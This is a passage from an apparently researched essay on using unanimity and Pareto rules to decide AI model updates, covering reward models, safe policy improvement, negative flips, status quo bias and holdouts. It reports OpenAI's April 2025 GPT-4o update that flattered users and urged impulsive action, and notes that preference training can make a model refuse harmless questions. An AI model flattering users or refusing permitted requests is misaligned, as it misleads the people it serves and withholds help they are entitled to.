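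In the original example, as Hollender and Kraiczy describe it, two people score answers with weights of (1, 1) and (−1, 0). They disagree about most of the answers, and the reward model learns weights close to (1, 0). Both people score a small change of (−0.01, 0.02) at +0.01, but the reward model scores it at about −0.01, so further training would move the assistant away from something both people want.

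A larger reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can also arise with more flexible formulas (polynomials of any fixed degree) and with simple neural networks of any fixed width, if their weights have a suitable limit. They expect the same of the much larger networks that developers use, but have not proved it. For each type of model, they construct a set of answers for which the problem arises, and the sets are larger for more flexible models. The proofs don't show how often this happens with the answers that people actually compare.

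Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that when at least two people want different things, a reward model with one weight per feature respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference equally and every pair differs by the same amount. A developer can make the differences the same size by rescaling them before training. In the example with three answers, rescaling alone is enough to make c score higher than b again, with best weights of about 0.68 and 0.73.

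The first condition is harder to meet because people compare whatever answers a model happens to produce. A developer might have to collect more of the rare kinds of comparison or give them more weight. In general, the developer needs to meet both conditions, since Hollender and Kraiczy also found a case where equal coverage fails because the differences vary in size.

They think their results matter most when a few written principles, such as honesty and helpfulness, replace voters, because large groups of people rarely all agree on which of two answers is better. But those rare agreements are exactly the cases in which a Pareto improvement is possible, so a reward model that gets them wrong misses some of the few changes that could pass the requirement.

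### Releasing an update only when the data support it

Since training can go wrong in these ways, a developer also needs a test before release. Researchers in *safe policy improvement* start with an old policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and replace it only if data show with high confidence that the new one is at least as good. The computer scientist Philip Thomas and colleagues developed several such methods. In 2019 they presented a general version called *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

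A Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a candidate and the second to test whether the candidate meets each requirement the user has set, such as "no worse than the old policy for nurses". If the candidate fails any test, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The test uses separate data because a candidate can look good by chance on the data used to choose it.

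Often all the data come from the old policy, so the tester has to estimate how the new one would have done. Suppose the old policy gave short answers 20 percent of the time and the new one will give them 60 percent of the time. The tester gives each short answer in the old records a weight of 3 and each long one a weight of 0.5. If users rated short answers 7 and long ones 5 on average, the estimated rating rises from 5.4 to 6.2.

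This method works badly for long texts, because the tester has to multiply the ratios for all the words. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 200 words, that one answer gets a weight of about 190 million. For a language model, letting volunteers try the new version makes more sense.

Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in 2019, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB. The new policy copies the old one where there are few records of an action in a given situation, and looks for improvements only where there is enough data. In 2021 Harsh Satija and colleagues extended the method to several goals at once, so that with high probability the new policy does about as well as the old one or better on every goal. They tested it on hospital records of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An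 assistant that followed this method could change how it answers common questions while leaving its answers about a rare disease unchanged. This would protect people with the disease from harmful updates, but they would also wait longest for improvements.

The amount of data a test needs depends on the number of groups. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 groups and wants at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing any of them. The usual method divides the 5 percent equally, which limits each test to a 0.005 percent chance of error. The developer needs this stricter limit if it decides separately for each group whether to switch that group to the new model.

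A single decision for everyone can use a lower confidence level. The developer approves a harmful update only if it passes the test for a group it harms, so 95 percent confidence in each test limits the risk of approving a harmful update to 5 percent. This limit holds only if the developer tests one update. If the developer tests 20 harmful versions on fresh data and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

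At either confidence level, an update that helps every group still has to pass 1,000 tests, one per group. Suppose the average gain in each group is a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), and each person tries both versions. With only one group, the developer would need about 860 people for a 90 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 independent tests, it would need about 2,900 people per group for a 90 percent chance of passing them all. At 99.995 percent confidence, it would need about 5,800 per group, or 5.8 million in total. With less data, the update will often fail and the developer will keep the default, even though the update would have harmed no group.

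An update is even less likely to pass if it makes no difference to some group. At 95 percent confidence, it passes the test for that group only 5 percent of the time, because data can hardly ever rule out a tiny loss when the true change is zero. Medical researchers deal with this by choosing a margin, a loss small enough to ignore.

A developer could do the same, but small losses can add up. If the margin is 0.1 and a group loses 0.09 in each of ten updates, it ends up 0.9 worse off even though every update may have passed. Comparing each new model with the original as well as with the one it replaces would reveal the accumulated loss.

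### Answers that the old model got right

Developers usually judge a new model by its average score, which can rise even if the model now fails at things the old one could do. Researchers call an answer that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in six updates of small open models. In the five updates between models of similar ability, the results were:

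| Test | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school math) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder math) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
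| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. One update of the Mistral model raised accuracy on GSM8K by 12.7 points, but the new version failed 132 of the 559 questions that the old version had answered correctly.

Some of these flips are probably luck. The models scored close to 25 percent on GPQA, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. If both versions guess, the new one will miss about three-quarters of the questions the old one happened to get right, without having lost any useful skill. The rates for school math are more worrying because a model is unlikely to get those answers right by guessing. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates for today's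 best models may be very different.

A negative flip is a loss on one question, and the same person may gain on others. Someone who asks about many subjects will probably be better off with a model that is more accurate on average. But someone who uses the assistant every day for one task, such as converting invoices into a spreadsheet, can lose everything they used it for. Unlike an average score, a test for negative flips can detect this loss if it includes that task.

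Two methods from 2024 reduce negative flips during training. One, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), trains a small add-on for the new model. The add-on learns from the old model where the new model with the add-on would choose the wrong next word, and from the new model elsewhere. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of all questions on a test of everyday language understanding.

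The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update negative flips rose slightly. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new model should keep the old one's mistakes if it can't correct them, because users may have learned to work around them.

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses flips caused by training on human preferences. Such training can make a model refuse harmless questions that it used to answer well. FlipGuard checks each training example and pulls the model back toward its earlier version only where the earlier version did better. With one common training method, it cut the share of summaries that an AI judge found worse than before from 48 to 23 percent. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it reduced both losses and gains, with the share judged worse falling from 32 to 28 percent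 and the share judged better falling from 50 to 44 percent.

Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model and sending it the 10 percent of questions on which the new one seemed most likely to fail. They estimated this risk partly from how differently the two models rated the same answer. The method repaired between 27 and 31 percent of the negative flips in three trials, compared with about 10 percent when questions were chosen at random. Overall accuracy rose clearly in only one trial, by 1.8 points. That trial was small, with only 17 negative flips, of which the method repaired five. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

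Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer would need separate data to choose them before release. The developer would also have to keep two models running, an expense OpenAI wanted to avoid when it retired GPT-4o.

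## How the requirement favors whatever behavior is the default

A developer that keeps its old model unless every group does at least as well with the new one holds the new model to a stricter standard. The old model stays whenever any group would do worse with the new one, even if most people dislike the old one. The behavior a shared AI system ends up with therefore depends heavily on the behavior it started with.

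In the earlier example, groups A, B and C want caution settings of 2, 5 and 8, and each loses one unit for every step away from its ideal. If the default is anywhere from 2 to 8, it can never change, because a lower setting is worse for C and a higher one is worse for A. This includes a default of 8, where C loses nothing and A loses 6.

Some changes can pass if the default lies outside that range. If the default is 0, all three groups want more caution. A loses 2 at both 0 and 4, so it accepts any setting up to 4 and vetoes anything higher. The table shows where the setting can end up once no Pareto improvement is left.

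| Default | Possible final settings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 to 8 | Same as the default |
| 9 | 7 to 8 |
| 10 | 6 to 8 |

The ranges for 0 and 10 don't overlap, so the same three groups, with the same wishes and the same rule, end up with a permissive assistant if the first version answered everything and a cautious one if it refused everything risky. Whoever chooses the first behavior therefore largely determines the final one. If the groups can trade caution against other settings, they can agree to move away from more defaults, but only to behaviors that leave nobody worse off than at the start.

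### Treating the options alike

A voting rule is *neutral* if it treats the options alike, so that reversing everyone's preferences reverses the result. Suppose the default is 6 and the proposal is 5. A and B prefer 5, but C prefers 6 and vetoes the change, so the setting stays at 6. If the preferences were reversed, so that A and B preferred 6 and C preferred 5, a neutral rule would have to choose 5. The unanimity rule keeps 6 in both cases, so it is not neutral.

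In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that favors neither option, treats all voters alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie. Like a unanimity requirement, a two-thirds rule favors the default, since three voters out of five can keep a default they like but cannot replace one they dislike.

Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, separate two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that the rule treats options unequally, and the other is that it treats people unequally because those who happen to like the default get more power. Formally, each group in the example has the same veto. But at a default of 8, C's veto protects its favorite setting, while A's veto can only stop a move above 8, which nobody wants.

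### Who writes the proposal

With a default of 0, the groups could settle on 2 or on 4, depending on who makes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied the proposer's power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using local votes on public spending. In their model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible offers voters a single budget. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The worse the fallback, the more spending voters will accept to avoid it.

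Suppose only C can make proposals, the others can only accept or refuse, and a group accepts if it is no worse off. C's best result is then:

| Default | Under unanimity | Under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under unanimity, C does better with a default of 0 than with a default of 3, although 3 is closer to what C wants. This is because A is unhappy enough with 0 to accept 4, but would refuse any increase from 3. Majority rule gives C even more power, because C needs only B's vote, and B prefers 8 to 0. A veto therefore restrains whoever controls the proposals, which is an advantage when a developer writes every update.

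Oregon's school districts provided evidence for the model. In some, the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open, and failed votes had closed schools for months. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Voters passed a budget at the first attempt in 69 districts, and the other 42 needed two to four votes. The pattern of proposals and votes supported the idea that officials used the fallback as a threat.

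A later change in the law allowed a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected the budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

Unlike Oregon's officials, an AI developer can often choose the fallback. If it announces a date for shutting down the old model and then asks users to approve the replacement, users are choosing between the replacement and nothing. They might accept advertisements or a personality they dislike, even though they would have refused these if they could keep the old model.

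### People whom the default already harms

A veto over changes doesn't help people who are harmed by the status quo. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, pointed out that a consent rule entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child. Sen made a similar point in 1970. If stopping Nero from burning Rome would have made Nero feel worse off, letting him burn it was Pareto-efficient.

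A veto over keeping the default as well as over changing it might seem fairer, but it can't work when people disagree about the setting. At a setting of 8, A would veto staying and C would veto leaving, and the assistant must have some setting. Rae concluded that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. When people disagree and one outcome has to apply to all of them, somebody will live with an outcome they refused.

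The political philosopher Brian Barry, one of the critics Rae drew on, used the example of passengers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. A unanimity rule can't settle their dispute until someone has decided whether smoking is allowed by default. Any one passenger who prefers that default can then block a change, whether that means a smoker blocking a ban or a nonsmoker blocking smoking.

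The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem in American constitutional law. In the early 20th century, the Supreme Court struck down labor laws, including a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week. Sunstein argues that the judges treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, and laws that changed it as interference, even though earlier law had helped create that distribution. A developer would make a similar mistake if it treated its model's current refusals as neutral, since they come from its own earlier training decisions.

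### The flattering update of April 2025

A veto can stop a bad update before release, but it can also block the update's reversal a few days later, once the new behavior has become the default. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

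Before the launch, the older version was the default, and a veto could have helped if OpenAI's expert testers had held it. Some of them had said that the new model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model's scores on OpenAI's tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

By Monday, the flattering version was the default, and a unanimity rule would have let anyone who liked it block its removal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million of them preferred the flattering version, 500 people would have had reason to veto the rollback. A Pareto test based on well-being would also have blocked the rollback if even one shy person was better off with the encouragement.

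One remedy is to define the default as the last version that everyone accepted. OpenAI could then have removed the update without asking, because users had never approved it. This fails if everyone approves an update and only later discovers the harm. Voting on each change separately would not prevent that. OpenAI believes several changes that each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined, so people could have accepted every change and then needed everyone's consent to undo them.

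The rule could instead include a trial period, for example 30 days in which any user can restore the previous version. People harmed by an update could then veto it until the trial ended. OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days, but a slower harm, such as growing dependence on the assistant, might appear only after the trial had ended.

### The case for starting from the present

Buchanan defended the status quo as a starting point without claiming that it was good. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty*, he wrote that "we start from here". He said that almost everyone would prefer some other set of rules, but only one set exists, and a reformer has to explain how to get from it to something better. *The Status of the Status Quo* (Buchanan, 2004) reviews how a status quo is defined, how it emerges and what value it has.

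The fact that change starts from the present doesn't show that people who benefit from the present should be able to block change. Buchanan needed a second argument for that. As Munger and Vanberg explain, he doubted that anyone can measure whether a change is good independently of whether people agree to it. Anyone who wants to override C must therefore say what standard they are using and why it should bind C. This is a serious challenge to a developer, which would usually rely on its own view of what users need.

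Most defaults fail the same test, which weakens this defense. *Buchanan at the American Founding* notes that the Constitutional Convention did not obtain the consent of Black Americans, who made up nearly one-fifth of the population. The founding thus fell short of Buchanan's standard. *Constitutional Economics Constitutional Politics* calls it "utterly wrong" to let the beneficiaries of injustice veto efforts to end it.

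Buchanan answered that reformers should negotiate with these beneficiaries. In an online discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), the economist Peter Boettke describes reforms in this framework as hypotheses, which fail if others won't agree to them. Reformers who want agreement must be ready to compensate the people who would lose. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, under which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but is not always necessary. That reading is easier to defend, but it does not give everyone a veto.

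People who benefit from a default may also give up part of that benefit if they doubt the default will last. In Buchanan's example, A and B would end up with 10 and 2 units if they fought, so they make a peace agreement that gives them 15 and 7. Later, A comes to believe that a fight would now leave each of them with 6. A may then accept a new split of 13 and 9 to keep the peace.

The same could happen with an assistant set at 8. Suppose all three groups expect that, if they don't agree on a change, a regulator is equally likely to leave the setting at 8 or impose 2. Without an agreement, A and C each expect to lose 3, the same as at 5, and B would much prefer 5, so the default of 8 is no longer permanent. But C gives way only because A's complaints might persuade a regulator, and a minority without that influence would get nothing.

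Another reason to favor existing rules is practical. Munger and Vanberg quote Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan's argument that rules help people predict one another's behavior, and that changing the rules destroys this information. Users who have learned what an assistant will and won't do lose some of that knowledge with each update. This is a good reason for fewer updates and longer notice, but not for keeping a harmful default forever.

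### Should it be easier to block than to act?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a danger they call the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value will decide for everyone. Suppose five people review a harmful update, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The update gets out 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5) if any one of them can release it, but only once in 100,000 times if all five must approve.

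The same arithmetic is also an argument against vetoes. If all five must approve, 41 percent of good updates fail. If four approvals are enough, about 8 percent of good updates fail and about 0.05 percent of harmful ones pass. If good and harmful updates are equally common, requiring the fifth approval is worthwhile only when releasing a harmful update is more than 729 times as bad as losing a good one. That could be true of an update that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it seems very unlikely for a change in tone.

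Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also wanted blocking to be easier than acting. He imagined a very powerful AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI should need broad agreement among these wishes to steer people toward a specific future, but less agreement to prevent something. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and "listen carefully for 'no'".

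He imagined an 80 percent chance that our far wiser future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but was probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The guess may be wrong, and preserving cheesecakes leaves more options open.

Yudkowsky's proposal differs from a unanimity rule in two ways. First, it takes account of how strongly people feel, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent might counter a weak, confused preference of 60 percent, but one person's mild objection would not. Second, it requires more agreement for steering toward a narrow range of futures, not for departing from the status quo as such. A caution setting of 5 is no narrower than a setting of 6, so neither would need more agreement. The argument fits changes that are hard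 to undo, such as deleting the only copy of an old model, much better than it fits ordinary updates.

### When nobody knows who will lose

People may also block a change because they can't tell how it will affect them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how a majority can reject a reform that a majority would support once it was in place.

In their example, scaled to 100 voters, 40 people know that they will each gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody knows who is in which group. Each of the 60 therefore expects

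(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067,

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and the total gain would have exceeded the total loss. The voters are not afraid of risk, and they have made no mistake in their reasoning.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In a second example, 10 people know that they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, so each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015. All 100 vote yes, and 70 of them come to regret it. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that mistakenly passing a reform has less lasting effects than mistakenly rejecting one, because voters see the results only of the reforms they pass and can repeal the ones they regret. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed trade reforms and later firmly supported them.

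A unanimity rule makes this worse. The first reform fails even if everyone knows how it will affect them, because the 40 losers veto it. The second passes because all 100 expect to gain, but when 70 of them turn out to lose, the 30 winners can veto its repeal. Under majority rule, the 70 losers could have repealed it.

A trial can show people which group they are in, and under majority rule the first reform would then survive. But support after a trial doesn't prove that a change was worthwhile. In a 2004 reply to Fernandez and Rodrik, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone points out that people adapt to a reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge. Suppose a new assistant takes someone five hours to learn and then saves them four. They would refuse the change beforehand, but once they have spent the five hours, going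 back would only lose them the four they expect to save. People also tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, which makes them more likely to keep whatever they have now.

### Which behavior is the default?

So far the default has been a known setting, but people could reasonably disagree about what a real AI system's default is. Suppose the current model's caution is 6, but the written specification calls for 5. Suppose also that an assistant at a group's ideal setting is worth 5 units more to that group than having no assistant, and that its value falls by one unit for each step away from the ideal.

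| What counts as the default | Possible final settings |
|---|---|
| The current model | 6 |
| The written specification | 5 |
| Refusing anything risky | 6 to 8 |
| No assistant at all | 3 to 7 |

If the current model is the default, C can stop the developer from making the model follow its specification. If the specification is the default, the developer may correct the model without asking anyone, even though C will notice a loss. If refusal is the default, C is guaranteed a setting within two steps of its ideal, while A will be at least four steps from its own, even though refusal looks like a safe default. If the default is no assistant, A and C are treated alike, but whoever makes the proposal can choose from a wide range of settings.

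The current model also keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The company didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. If each version becomes the default on release, a developer can shift the default through updates it considers too minor for a vote, and users can veto only later changes.

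A developer can change a shared system by doing nothing, because an old model such as GPT-4o stops running unless the developer keeps paying for it. If a unanimity rule counts retirement as a change, one user can force the developer to run a model indefinitely by vetoing its retirement. If the rule doesn't, the developer can avoid every veto by letting the old model's retirement date pass.

A model that stays the same can become worse for its users, because doctors withdraw old advice, governments change tax rules, and criminals invent new scams. A nurse who relies on such a model will gradually get worse answers. A rule that protects the model's behavior would preserve those answers, while a rule that protects users' well-being would require the developer to update them.

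### Rules that expire, and other defaults

One way to weaken the default is to make every rule expire unless people renew it. People harmed by a rule could then refuse to renew it. Wicksell's own proposal worked partly like this. Rae notes that it required unanimity to sustain public spending as well as to increase it, so the fallback was no spending. That protects people from paying for old programs they don't want, but it gives the advantage to anyone who would rather the state did nothing.

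Expiry can also strengthen whoever proposes the renewal. In 1976 Congress was considering a bill to make federal programs justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might increase the power of agencies whose work most members would not want to lose. Such an agency could propose a large budget, and Congress would have to accept it or risk getting nothing.

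An AI developer could do the same. Using the values in the last table, an assistant with a caution setting of 5 is worth 2 to A, 5 to B and 2 to C. If the assistant shuts down unless everyone renews it, the developer can add advertisements that lower its value to each group by almost 2, and all three will accept. If the fallback is last year's version without advertisements, any group can refuse them. The Oregon schools example suggests that this difference matters in practice.

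Expiry is more promising for a single rule that people could manage without. For example, a rule that makes the assistant refuse to discuss a certain drug could lapse after two years unless everyone renews it. Patients who need the information would no longer have to persuade every supporter of the rule. But anyone who wanted the assistant to answer could block renewal, so the advantage of the default would pass from people who want caution to people who don't.

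A lottery could make the result independent of the first version. If the groups fail to agree, the developer picks one at random and uses its ideal setting. With equal chances, A and C each expect to lose (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3, and B expects to lose 2. The only setting that leaves no group worse off than the lottery is 5. If the chances instead follow group size, and A has 80 percent of the users while B and C have 10 percent each, the only such setting is 2.9.

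This gives larger groups more influence, as a majority vote does, but a small group still pulls the result toward its ideal. It also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. With equal chances, if A says it wants 0 and the others believe it, the agreed setting falls from 5 to about 4.3. The threat works only if the developer is prepared to run an assistant at 2 or 8 when the talks fail.

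## Holdouts, and what happens when the threshold is lowered

A veto protects people who would lose from a change, but people who would gain from it have a veto too. They can refuse the change and ask for something in return for agreeing. Economists call someone who does this a *holdout*.

### How demands outgrow the gain

The bridge in the earlier example costs 75 and is worth 60, 30 and 10 to three people, so building it brings them a total gain of 25. The third person knows that nobody gains anything unless all three consent, and can therefore demand 24 of the 25. The other two should still accept, since sharing the last unit is better than having no bridge. But each of them can make the same demand. If two people ask for 24 each, their demands total 48, which is more than the 25 available, so the bridge isn't built even though all three want it.

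If a change brings a total gain of G and n people have a veto, each can ask for almost all of G, but they can agree only if their demands average no more than G/n. In a group of a million, 101 people who each want 1 percent of the gain can block a change even if everyone else asks for nothing. Holding out also carries little risk in a large group, because someone whose equal share is a millionth of the gain can lose only that millionth and might win far more.

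Holdouts can demand other changes to the system instead of money. Suppose groups A, B and C all want an update that would halve an assistant's factual errors, and the assistant's caution setting is 6. Group A says it will consent only if the developer also lowers caution to 5, and group C only if the developer raises it to 7. The developer can't do both, so the errors stay. From the outside, a holdout also looks the same as someone with a real objection, because both refuse.

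### Bargaining in the laboratory

Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of bargaining to make unanimity slow and costly. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. Each member proposed a split, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer drew one of the proposals to count. If it had enough votes, the game ended. If it didn't, the money shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. They played 15 times for money, with new partners each time.

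Under majority rule, 87 percent of first-round proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because three people agree less often than two. But individuals were also more likely under unanimity to refuse an offer of about 30 percent of the money, roughly what they could expect from another round. They refused such offers 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. About 90 percent of people accepted better offers, with no clear difference between the voting rules.

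Miller and Vanberg think people were more willing to refuse under unanimity because nobody could leave them out of the next proposal. But refusing gained them very little. In the 22 cases under unanimity where someone refused the proposal that counted, the rejected offers averaged 28 percent of £20. The next offers averaged 32 percent, but the total had shrunk to £18, so the average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76.

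The delay also cost little relative to its benefit. A failed first round cost a group £2, so the expected loss was about 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. In return, almost every proposal under unanimity gave all three people at least 30 percent, whereas under majority rule more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one person nothing. Someone who disliked risk could sensibly have chosen unanimity here. The result might be different if delay cost more, or if the students had been able to talk and make threats.

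Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups rejected proposals more often under both majority and unanimity rule. They had expected unanimity to add more delay in large groups than in small ones, but it didn't. This is mildly encouraging for a panel of users, though a laboratory group is far smaller than the public that uses an AI system.

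Delay can be useful. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2023), Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman studied groups that might have more to divide if they waited. Suppose three people can share £20 today or £24 tomorrow, and each is equally likely to make tomorrow's proposal, so each expects £8 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can win one vote with £8 and keep £12, so the group settles at once and forgoes the extra £4. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give £8 to each of the others and would keep only £4, so the proposer prefers to wait. In theory, a group never settles too early under unanimity, and the experiment supported this. Unanimity could therefore help when another month of testing would improve an AI update.

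Most changes to an assistant's behavior adjust a setting rather than divide money. *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people voted on positions on a two-dimensional map. Groups reached a Pareto-efficient position sooner under majority rule than under unanimity, and were more likely to end at one. Once at an efficient position, they were equally likely to leave it under either rule. An earlier conference version (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2009) reported that complete information did not change the main result.

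Unanimity allows only changes that everyone accepts, which blocks many routes to an efficient position. Suppose the caution setting is 10, and A, B and C want 2, 5 and 8. Every setting from 2 to 8 is efficient. If someone proposes a whole number from 0 to 9 at random, majority rule will accept any of the seven efficient settings, but unanimity will accept only three of them (6, 7 and 8). For example, a majority would accept a move from 10 to 5, but C would block it under unanimity because it increases C's loss from 2 to 3. Majority rule can therefore be better at reaching efficient outcomes, but it gives less protection to people who are outvoted.

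The comparison changes again when people can trade votes. If they can't, majority rule gives the best average result under the assumptions of the Rae–Taylor theorem. In computer simulations with trading, Charroin and Vanberg found that unanimity did better once the group had enough proposals to decide on. A made-up example suggests why:

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
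| X | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Y | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | −6 |

Neither X nor Y has a majority by itself. If A and B agree to support each other's proposals, both pass, and the three groups together lose 2. Under unanimity, C blocks the trade. Charroin and Vanberg also ran an experiment, in which people made only some of the available deals. Deals that hurt outsiders were less common than others, so real groups may do less damage through such trades than the simulations suggest.

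### When people refuse because they have doubts

People sometimes refuse a change because they aren't sure it is good. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) studied groups whose members all wanted the same outcome but each knew only a little.

The computer secretly picked a blue jar or a red jar and privately showed each of nine people one ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Choosing red stood for keeping the status quo. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine people voted for it. Under majority rule with a veto, each person could vote blue, vote red or veto blue, and the group chose blue if nobody vetoed it and most people voted for it.

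In one version, 70 percent of the balls matched the color of their jar, so a single ball was weak evidence. In the other, 99 percent of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30 percent of those in the red jar were red, so one red ball almost settled the matter. The groups made the following shares of mistakes in the second half of the experiment:

| Rule | Weak evidence | Strong evidence from one red ball |
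|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

When the evidence was weak, unanimity led to about three times as many mistakes as the other rules. Nine people drawing from the blue jar will all get a blue ball only 4 percent of the time (0.7^9), so somebody almost always has a reason to doubt. Under unanimity, that person must either block the choice or hide the doubt. Majority rule with a veto lets them vote against the choice without blocking it. When one red ball was strong evidence, simple majority rule did worst because the majority could outvote the person who knew better. The difference between the two rules with a veto was small enough to be due to chance.

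In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off. That was weak evidence, better suited to a vote against the launch than to a veto. A tester who finds that a new model gives working instructions for a bomb has strong evidence and should be able to stop the release alone. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue on theoretical grounds in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* that groups that want unanimous consent should use majority rule with a veto.

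This improves how a group uses what its members know, but it doesn't stop holdouts, because everyone keeps a veto. The people in the experiment had no reason to hold out, since they all earned the same.

### Oil fields and the EU Council

American oil companies faced the holdout problem with far more at stake. Oil moves underground, so when several firms lease land above the same field, each has a reason to pump quickly before its neighbors take the oil. The rush raises costs and leaves more oil in the ground. The firms can avoid this waste through *unitization*, in which one firm runs the whole field and they all share the proceeds.

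The economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap showed in 1985 that oil firms often failed to agree on how to share the proceeds of running a field as a single unit, although all of them could gain. In 1975, units that covered a whole field produced only 20 percent of the oil in Texas and 38 percent in Oklahoma. In seven units they studied closely, the talks took four to nine years. Each firm knew its own lease best, so the others couldn't tell a fair demand from a bluff. In the Slaughter field in West Texas, the owners ended up with 28 separate units and spent about $156 million on extra wells along the borders to keep oil from moving between them.

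Oklahoma allowed the owners of a large enough part of an oil field to require the rest to join in running it as a single unit, while Texas relied on voluntary agreement. The share of oil produced from fields run this way was much higher in Wyoming, at 82 percent. Many of Wyoming's fields were on federal land, where the government encouraged firms to sign before drilling had shown whose lease was best. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that people agree more easily when they don't yet know who will win.

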